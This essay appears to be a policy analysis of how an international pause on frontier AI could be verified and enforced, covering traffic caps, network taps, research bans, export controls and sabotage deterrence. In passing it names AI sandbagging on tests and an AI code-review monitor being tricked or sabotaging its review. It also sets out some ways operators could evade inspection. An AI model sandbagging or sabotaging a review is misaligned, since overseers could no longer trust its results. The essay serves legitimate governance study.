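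**Traffic between chips.** During training, copies of a model on different servers have to keep sharing updates, but they don't need to communicate when answering users' requests (inference). Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured about 1 gigabyte per second between two servers during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during inference, a 100,000-fold difference. They propose a cap of 1 megabyte per second. Image generation, the most demanding inference they tried, peaked at 0.7 megabytes per second, while training under the cap would take unreasonably long. The rules would have to allow for loading a model onto the chips, which briefly exceeds the cap.

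They also tried to cheat using DiLoCo, a method in which the servers train separately and synchronise only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic about a hundredfold. The mechanism still worked, though better methods of this kind are the main threat to it. The cap is attractive because inspectors see only how much data moves, not the data itself.

But a cap on traffic between groups of chips doesn't restrict what happens inside a group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 closely connected chips. At 40% use, one such group would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without exchanging data with any other group. Under MIRI's limit, the groups would have to be much smaller or inspectors would need an additional check.

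**Repeating some of the work.** Inspectors would learn most by rerunning a sample of the work the operator says it did. The operator won't want to show them its models or its customers' data, so *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from 2026, proposes a way to check the work while keeping both private. Devices called network taps copy the traffic and convert it into hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes but don't reveal it. The inspectors receive the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer on its own premises. That computer checks the work and gives the inspectors only an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand.

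The operator has to commit to every hash before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose, so it can't make up a cover story afterwards. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

So inspectors can check a tiny fraction of millions of records and still have a good chance of catching a cheat, if rerunning a job reliably exposes a false record. It may not, because a model can give slightly different outputs when it runs the same job twice, and stray radiation can corrupt a file. Inspectors would have to excuse some mismatches or the agreement would soon collapse, but if they accepted every excuse, cheats would blame the equipment.

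Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the cables entering and leaving a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on the much heavier traffic between chips inside would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) states that taps on the external cables don't directly prevent secret work inside the building, only the removal of its results. An operator could still try to smuggle results out, for example by encoding them in the exact timing of ordinary messages.

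Chips could also keep their own records of what they run. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but each side would have to trust hardware that the other side, or a company under its influence, might have altered. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a weakness by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits, which is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Many existing chips might also need replacing.

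A secure processor fitted next to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it, would avoid some of that. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

### What is ready now

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states couldn't verify rules about data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. The study makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms improve rapidly and that training can easily be spread over many sites. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run, but they expect that for now a determined state could get round both the on-chip features and the external devices.

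The first trials on working equipment are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot in which the hardware engineering firm is combining network taps with recomputation on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a tougher test on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute's security team will attack the system using a plan that Lucid won't see in advance, and the results will become public even if the system fails.

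Lucid says this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also aims to estimate a chip's computing work from its power use to within 10%. That would be useful progress, but in a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a 10% error that always favoured the operator would be enough to hide one forbidden run a month under MIRI's limit. Lucid also reports that the field is behind schedule on securing the computers that do the rerunning, checking that engineers have installed the taps properly, and physical security.

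AI Frontiers argues that inspections don't need to wait for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, internal messages and records of every computing job. Companies already log most of this for their own purposes. Inspectors could also question staff and use AI to search the records for anything suspicious. Scher and Thiergart make the milder claim that greater access can often substitute for missing technology.

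A large training run would be unlikely to escape notice under those conditions, but each country's inspectors would see the other's most valuable commercial secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of these. That may be true, but a government that thinks it is ahead is unlikely to give its rival secrets the rival would otherwise have to steal. The plan is also designed for companies. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and those agencies would be much less willing to let foreign inspectors read their files. They may accept only the privacy-preserving methods.

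### Is the tested model the real one?

Governments may also want to test one another's models, for instance for hacking ability. An operator could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. Inspectors can guard against this by taking a hash of the model during the test and checking that the model in use has the same one. Inspectors could run the test in a sealed-off part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so that they don't see the model and the operator doesn't see the questions. Nvidia already sells chips with such a feature, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

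The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current methods as enough to prove which version of a model is running. Companies have a reason to build such a check even without a treaty, because it lets them detect tampering by their own staff.

A test can still be a poor one even when the model is known to be genuine. Hashing can't detect "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it could. Harack and colleagues list this among the open-ended problems.

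### Running models, and training across many sites

Limits on training don't restrict inference, so a company could still run an existing model on 100,000 chips as a huge team of AI researchers. Chip tracking would show that the chips existed but not how they were being used. A traffic cap wouldn't stop the work, because the cap is designed to allow inference.

Inspectors would therefore need separate rules to check. AI Frontiers suggests measuring how much compute a company devotes to running models internally, auditing the largest jobs, and limiting how long AI agents may work on their own. People inside the company could check such rules fairly easily, but no one could tell from a power sensor whether an agent was designing a drug or a better AI. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model, and suggest security strong enough to stop copies from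 leaving a monitored data centre. That could work for future models, but not for those anyone can already download.

The boundary between training and inference is also less clear than the experiments suggest. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and developers adjust it to favour the better ones, so much of the computation is inference. Kimpson's recordings didn't include this kind of training.

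Training spread over many sites is a harder problem for the 16-chip limit. Sixty clusters of 16 H100s contain 960 chips, which could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month if the slow connections between them did not reduce efficiency. In practice they would, but DiLoCo and its successors are designed to limit the loss. Satellites would not detect sixty small server rooms. Chip tracking might not help either, because each cluster would be legal until its owners connected it to the others for a joint run. Inspectors could require the owners to register their clusters and restrict their internet connections, but that would largely remove the exemption for small users.

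## Could a ban on some AI research be checked?

Even if inspectors could account for every large cluster of AI chips, better algorithms would still weaken a cap on training. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, something that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2×10²² FLOP

after four years. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could perform that many in about three weeks at 40% of their top speed. Inspectors would therefore also have to check that researchers were obeying the draft's limits on research.

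### How fast a cap wears away

Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that puts it at 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6, but it holds training data and model size fixed, which leaves out much of what developers have improved.

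| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 9.8 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 2 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years |

Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress would slow during a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain to two changes: the switch to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help more in bigger training runs. A modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design it replaced at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. So some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from a few old ones that became more useful as developers scaled up, and a cap on training size would stop that scaling. But the experiments went no higher than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from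 there to 10²³.

Better data may matter as much as better algorithms, and a compute cap does little to limit data. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. MIRI's draft would let today's large models keep running, so people could still use them to train small models this way unless the research rules forbade it.

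Growing stocks of chips cause a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both stop at a fixed level of capability while their compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated, but after two years it would need less than six. Each side then has less time to respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and in the main example the agreement is no longer worth keeping after about 19 months. The numbers come from an invented scenario, but it is hard to dispute that growing compute makes cheating faster. MIRI's council could slow this growth by limiting chip production.

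### Watching people as well as chips

Past experience suggests that a strict chip limit wouldn't restrict research on algorithms much, even though researchers need chips to test new ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two openly downloadable models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute the researchers used. About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The training runs in the original transformer paper added up to about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could repeat in under two hours.

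These figures leave out failed experiments, work inside closed companies, and everything developers do to a model after its main training. The requirements are also rising, and on current trends the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret group with eight chips could find promising methods without knowing which would improve a frontier model. But Barnett points out that a shortage of chips might push researchers towards methods suited to small clusters, and those are the methods a treaty most needs to prevent.

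Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft, knows of no method that could find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, so in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) Scher looks for other ways to catch forbidden research. The paper considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with its own hidden data centre. A well-known AI company might continue forbidden work alongside its legal business. Academics or hobbyists with few chips might continue out of conviction, though they would probably progress slowly unless they found a completely new approach.

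The paper lists 28 mechanisms, sorted by what they are aimed at.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI-assisted code review, review of papers before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, scanning what people ask AI models to do |
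| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Not building or releasing AI that can do AI research, keeping algorithms secret |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last row, don't check anything in the usual sense, but they could make other countries more confident. The list covers possibilities, several of which don't yet exist in usable form.

**Whistleblower rewards** would be among the easiest checks to set up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests adding asylum for informants and their families. But a secret state project pays no fines, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards themselves. Larger projects would also be more likely to be exposed. If each person on a project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of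 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, compared with 10% for a team of ten.

**Interviews** are feasible because few people work on frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 for two hours twice a year would take about a dozen full-time interviewers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

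People can lie in interviews. Suppose ten of the 5,000 work on a secret project, and a lie detector catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag eight of the ten, along with 499 honest people. Real polygraphs may do worse, since scientists haven't established that they work for screening. Interviews could still help investigators decide where to look next. Giving researchers other work would also help. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they had less reason to sell their skills.

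**Resident auditors** have a good precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would place auditors in selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. But AI research would be harder to monitor than a reactor, because a researcher can have an idea at the office and test it somewhere else. Some of the auditors would also work for a rival government, unlike the nuclear inspectors.

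**AI-assisted code review** would reveal less to outsiders. An AI model would read an organisation's code and experiment records and tell inspectors only whether it had found something forbidden. Programmers already use similar tools to look for bugs. Inspectors would have to make sure that the model saw all the code, couldn't be tricked, and wasn't sabotaging the review. The model would also need to recognise new training methods, and a model that understood AI research that well might be able to do some of the research itself.

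Reviewing the code for training runs in monitored data centres may be more useful than any of these against a group with only a few secret chips. Such a group would want to try its discoveries on a large cluster, and an unfamiliar method in the code would show that somebody had done forbidden research. A state with a large hidden data centre could avoid this check. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for a research ban.

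If AI research were illegal, most people and investors would presumably stop without anyone watching them. Scher's informal guess, labelled speculative in the paper, is that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If it fell to 10% and the speed of progress is proportional to effort, the hundredfold drop that takes 4.2 years at the threefold rate would take 42 years. If speed instead depends on the square root of effort, because each extra researcher adds less, the drop would take 13 years. Even that would give a treaty much more time. But the remaining effort would come disproportionately from the most determined people and the best-hidden state programmes.

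### When AI does the research

Most of these methods assume that people do the research. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can replace them. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it. Anyone with a copy of a sufficiently capable model and a small cluster could then do the research without recruiting people who might report it for a whistleblower's reward.

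Even if a developer deleted a model, copies could remain. The best openly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers save many copies during training. Barnett says that proving to another country that every copy has been deleted is an unsolved problem.

An agreement would then need the controls on running models that Scher and colleagues mention but hardly develop. Inspectors could require data centres to scan requests and answers for forbidden research, but users might disguise a question about training methods as something else. Alternatively, chips could be restricted to running models on an approved list. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record. Neither method would work on chips that inspectors haven't found.

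Machines would be easier to police than people in one respect. A data centre can log everything a model writes, and far fewer people would object to that than to constant surveillance of human scientists.

In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues argued that the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect immediately, but warned that further progress could change this.

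METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal work. It found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency sped up by the same factor, it would become roughly eightfold, and the hundredfold drop would take 2.2 years instead of 4.2.

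People still direct the work. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, although METR saw signs that this would change soon. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes that threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress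 in one.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the narrower skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results. They gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, with a separate AI agent to write the code and a single H100 GPU for up to 40 hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempts, though the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The problems gave quick feedback and people had chosen them in advance, so the result doesn't show that a model could run a research programme.

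For a treaty, the hardware used in the experiments matters as much as the score. They used a sixteenth as many chips as MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Opus 5.5 itself runs in large data centres, where inspectors could scan its work, but they couldn't scan the work of a downloaded model of similar skill. The best downloadable models are some months behind the frontier.

The 2025 claim that the agreement as drafted is technically sufficient no longer holds, because it depended on models not being much help with research. A revised agreement might still be enough, because for now the strongest research models belong to a few companies, which could keep them secure and let inspectors monitor what they do. That would no longer be enough once a model that can do frontier research without people is stolen or available to download.

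### Free inquiry, privacy and where to draw the line

Under such a ban, scientists could go to prison for research that is ordinary today. The United States has done something similar with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about their design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

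Scher and colleagues also cite American export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996. That example is less encouraging, since strong encryption was spreading online well before the rules changed. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which shows that scientists sometimes accept limits willingly. However, no industry worth trillions of dollars depended on those experiments.

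The privacy objection is strongest against measures such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, or secure offices where phones are banned. A treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let inspectors track some researchers' jobs and whereabouts. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression, and prefers automated checks that involve a human only when they find something suspicious.

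Supporters of a ban can also argue that it would protect most people's privacy. If algorithms keep improving, home computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models, and governments might then want to monitor everyone's computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and doubt it would work. Watching a few thousand specialists now could prevent that wider surveillance, provided the research ban holds.

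A harder objection to answer is that nobody can say in advance which research is dangerous. MIRI's draft permits work on particular applications and restricts methods that significantly improve general AI. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate between languages. An official applying the draft's rules that year might well have approved the work, yet the transformer became the basis of nearly every leading model. Safety research can also produce methods that the draft would restrict. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful.

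The draft addresses this with a permanent office that would answer scientists' questions and revise the categories as the field changes. Researchers in sensitive areas might also have to register their plans beforehand. These measures would prevent honest mistakes and make it harder for a cheat to plead ignorance, but they wouldn't help the office predict where an idea will lead. An office worried about missing another breakthrough like the transformer would have reason to forbid a lot of harmless work.

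Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to stay employed and within the law. That would be less intrusive than searching laptops, but it could make forbidden research harder to detect. Published papers are one of the easiest ways for inspectors to notice such research, and people who can no longer publish might keep their results to themselves.

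## What could be done about states that refuse or cheat?

Inspectors can report a hidden data centre, but only governments can act on the report, and their options depend on the kind of state they face. A state that never joined the agreement has broken no promise. A member that cheats in secret will deny it, so the others have to establish the facts before they respond. If a member leaves openly, the facts are clear, but it may already own large data centres.

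The table lists, from mildest to most severe, the possible responses described in MIRI's draft agreement and in a later MIRI article about states that stay outside the agreement.

| Response | What it involves | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of benefits | No use of members' data centres, import bans on AI services, closer monitoring of members | Each government, or the council for a member |
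| Chip controls | No AI chips or chip-making machines; members may have to give up chips they own | Exporting governments, or the council for a member |
| Sanctions | Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans | Each government, though the council can call for them |
| Sabotage | Cyberattacks on AI projects | Any member |
| Military force | Seizing or destroying chips and data centres | Any member |

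A member that suspects another first complains to it directly. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the council can order closer monitoring, make the accused member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. Any member with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence may attack the project as a last resort without waiting for the council. It must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate if it was measured.

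The United States and China can each veto the council's decisions, so the council is unlikely to rule against either. Both can also block action against themselves in the UN Security Council. Enforcement against one of the two leading AI powers would therefore depend on what the other was willing to do.

Scher and colleagues base the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence against armed attacks, but training a model isn't an armed attack. A state outside the agreement also never consented to the members' promise about retaliation, and the Charter takes priority over any treaty that conflicts with it. Without the Security Council's approval, bombing such a state would probably be illegal whatever the members had agreed.

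### Holdouts, and how well chip controls work

A country outside the agreement could host research that members had banned, attract members' AI researchers, and sell cheaper AI services because its companies had no compliance costs. MIRI suggests making membership worthwhile by giving members access to shared data centres for approved uses, with technical help for poorer countries. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and markets, and researchers who moved there to do banned work would risk arrest.

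Chip controls are probably the members' strongest lever. If the United States, China and their close allies all took part, no outsider could make the best chips, and the ones it already had would gradually wear out. How much this achieves depends on the limit. A country with 1,000 H100s would have far too few to reach Aguirre's cap, and chip controls could keep it far behind today's frontier, but it could still break MIRI's stricter limit in about a month. It could also keep improving its algorithms, although MIRI expects it would need many years to cancel out the members' advantage in chips.

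American controls on chips for China are the best available test of this approach. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere, according to the US export control agency's statement in Quartz (2026). But Chinese companies could still rent chips. The agency had advised that providing computing power wasn't an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for Chinese companies.

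Other gaps came from changes in policy. In May 2025 the US government announced that it wouldn't enforce a worldwide chip rule from the last days of the Biden administration. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this gave Chinese companies abroad a way to obtain chips until new guidance closed the gap a year later, and that it is unclear how many they obtained. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had. In January 2026, the government had already begun to review applications to sell H200-class chips to China itself case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes one condition, which caps the computing power of these exports at half of what American customers receive.

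Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has also covered rented computing power. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies from China, or from about 20 other restricted countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already rent out more than that have 90 days to get a licence. Most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the customer is American. The United States may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

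It is too early to know whether the rule works. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take

10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 4×10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3×10⁶ seconds,

or about 39 days, to reach MIRI's cap, and over a century to reach Aguirre's. So a Chinese company could rent enough chips to break the lower limit without anyone needing a licence. The rule does count data centres that share work as one, but its success depends on their owners finding out who really controls each customer. It may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the agency had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority, and sees signs of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

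Export controls on chips do restrict Chinese companies, which would hardly have rented chips in Malaysia if they could have bought equally good ones at home. But the controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from staying within months of the frontier. An international agreement would close some of the gaps, because inspectors would monitor every large data centre and China would help enforce the rules. Exporting countries would still be tempted to relax controls when sales or diplomacy seemed more urgent, and the controls might have to last for decades.

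### How much warning would anyone get?

A state that cheats secretly could finish a small training run before the complaints procedure ends. Ten thousand H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, while the accused government has five days to explain itself. Once the council calls for an inspection, the host has to grant access within 24 hours, but by then the cheating state could have copied the finished model and hidden it elsewhere, which sanctions could punish but not undo. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, 100,000 H100s would take ten months to reach it, which leaves time for inspections, negotiation and some economic pressure.

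A government that accuses another of cheating also has to convince other governments without exposing its spies. Closer monitoring is a sensible first response, since it does little harm if the accusation is wrong.

If a state openly leaves the agreement, the other members have to respond within its breakout time, which is how long it would need to build superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, but if it took 10²⁷ FLOP, a state that expelled the inspectors and took over a million H100s could finish the training in about a month. Sanctions usually take far longer than that to change a government's mind, so the remaining members would have to choose between sabotage, force and doing nothing.

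Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give everyone years to try milder measures, but it would be extremely expensive. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would be worth more than $600 billion, and people would also lose the services that run on them. Keeping the chips, as MIRI's draft does, avoids those losses, but enforcement might have to become violent much sooner.

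One intermediate option, mentioned by Scher and colleagues, is to move important data centres to third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew from the agreement. The owner could keep using its chips remotely until then. But the host would become a target in any crisis, and few governments would want their most valuable computers on foreign soil.

Breakout time would also shrink if research on algorithms continued. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a breakout that takes ten months today with 100,000 H100s would take a little over one month after two years. The draft would require a departing state to disable its large clusters during its year of notice, but this would prevent a quick breakout only if the state complied. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

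### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might threaten sabotage even without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) argue that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They reason that a state that built superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it and would endanger everyone if it lost control, so other powers would have a strong reason to stop the project in either case.

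Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would disrupt a rival's AI project before it was finished. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the rival a chance to back down.

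*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this can keep the peace only if each side can see the other's projects and disrupt them. Both sides also need to know roughly what would provoke an attack, and to be able to stop an exchange of attacks from growing into a war. Critics doubt that these conditions hold.

**Visibility.** Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular, because the threat depends on a red line that nobody can monitor without the inspections. To avoid this, a state would have to threaten something else, such as its rival's ordinary industry, which looks more like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that intelligence agencies already spy on AI projects, and that poor visibility makes a race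 dangerous with or without MAIM. Both points are fair, but governments would still need a way to find out what is happening inside a particular laboratory.

**Red lines.** Their main example of a red line is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could approach this line in many small steps, none of which would seem worth fighting over. Later events support their objection. Even with inside access, METR could say only that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, and a foreign spy would presumably find it harder to tell.

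Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can be useful without being precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on essential infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how devastating it would have to be. But a power grid failure is obvious, whereas AI can take over research gradually and out of sight. If automated research then led to superintelligence within days or weeks, as some critics fear, an attack to stop it would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years, and say that states could agree on earlier red lines if it happened faster.

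Sabotage may only delay an AI project, because developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. MIRI's critique says that in the war games its author knew of, sabotage had slowed AI development but never halted it.

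This matters because the prize is so large. Suppose a project succeeds with probability p despite the sabotage, success is worth G, and failure wastes an investment of C. Going ahead pays whenever

p × G > (1 − p) × C.

If sabotage stops nine projects in ten, a government that cares only about the average result will still go ahead when the prize is worth more than nine times the investment. World dominance would presumably be worth more than that, though a cautious government might stop anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps going, because defending data centres against attack takes money and time away from research.

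**Escalation.** As developers improve their defences, quiet sabotage may stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This would be hard for companies, which also have to keep out thieves and terrorists.

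### A substitute for an agreement, or a way to enforce one?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They call deterrence "scaffolding" for agreements, since a suspicious government won't accept a halt unless it can detect and stop cheating. Scher and colleagues, who propose a draft agreement, also regard deterrence as essential to making it work. Their draft therefore explicitly permits attacks, a possibility that many treaties leave implicit.

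Sabotage is more convincing as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. An agreement can base its red lines on things inspectors can count, such as chips and training compute, a change MIRI recommends to MAIM. An agreement also gives an accused state a chance to explain itself before anyone attacks. Without one, each government would have to guess how far its rival's AI had advanced and what that rival would tolerate.

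The political scientist Michael Mazarr would give up the threats altogether. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep watching each other closely, stay roughly level in AI, and make their societies and data centres harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over sabotage.

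This approach makes sense if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, so that no country suddenly gains the power to dominate the rest. It does much less to address the fear that any superintelligence would escape control, because it doesn't stop anyone from building one. Data centres that are hidden, scattered and well defended would also be harder to inspect, so a country that followed Mazarr's advice now could make a later agreement more difficult to enforce.

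### Threatening a nuclear power

Scher and colleagues cite three precedents for enforcement by force: the 1998 bombing of Iraq, Stuxnet, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The precedents make it plausible that a coalition would attack a smaller country's data centre, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone would attack one in the United States or China.

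Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might still do serious damage, but the victim could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 US nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected this, they could ignore China's threat to attack.

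The case for attacking a rival's project could be narrow, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a leader thinks the project has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and that an attack has a 50% chance of preventing it. The attack then lowers the risk of extinction by five percentage points. If the leader considers nuclear war as bad as extinction, attacking makes sense only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than five percentage points. Extinction is worse, so the limit should be somewhat higher. A leader who expected the attack to delay the project by only a year would have much less reason to order it.

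The threat is most believable when the government making it fears superintelligence. If its rival shares that fear, neither wants to build superintelligence and the threat is hardly needed. If the rival doesn't, it will probably see the threat as an attempt to hold it back, and may hide its data centres or hurry to finish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attitudes can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But those attitudes changed only after everyone could see that nuclear weapons worked.

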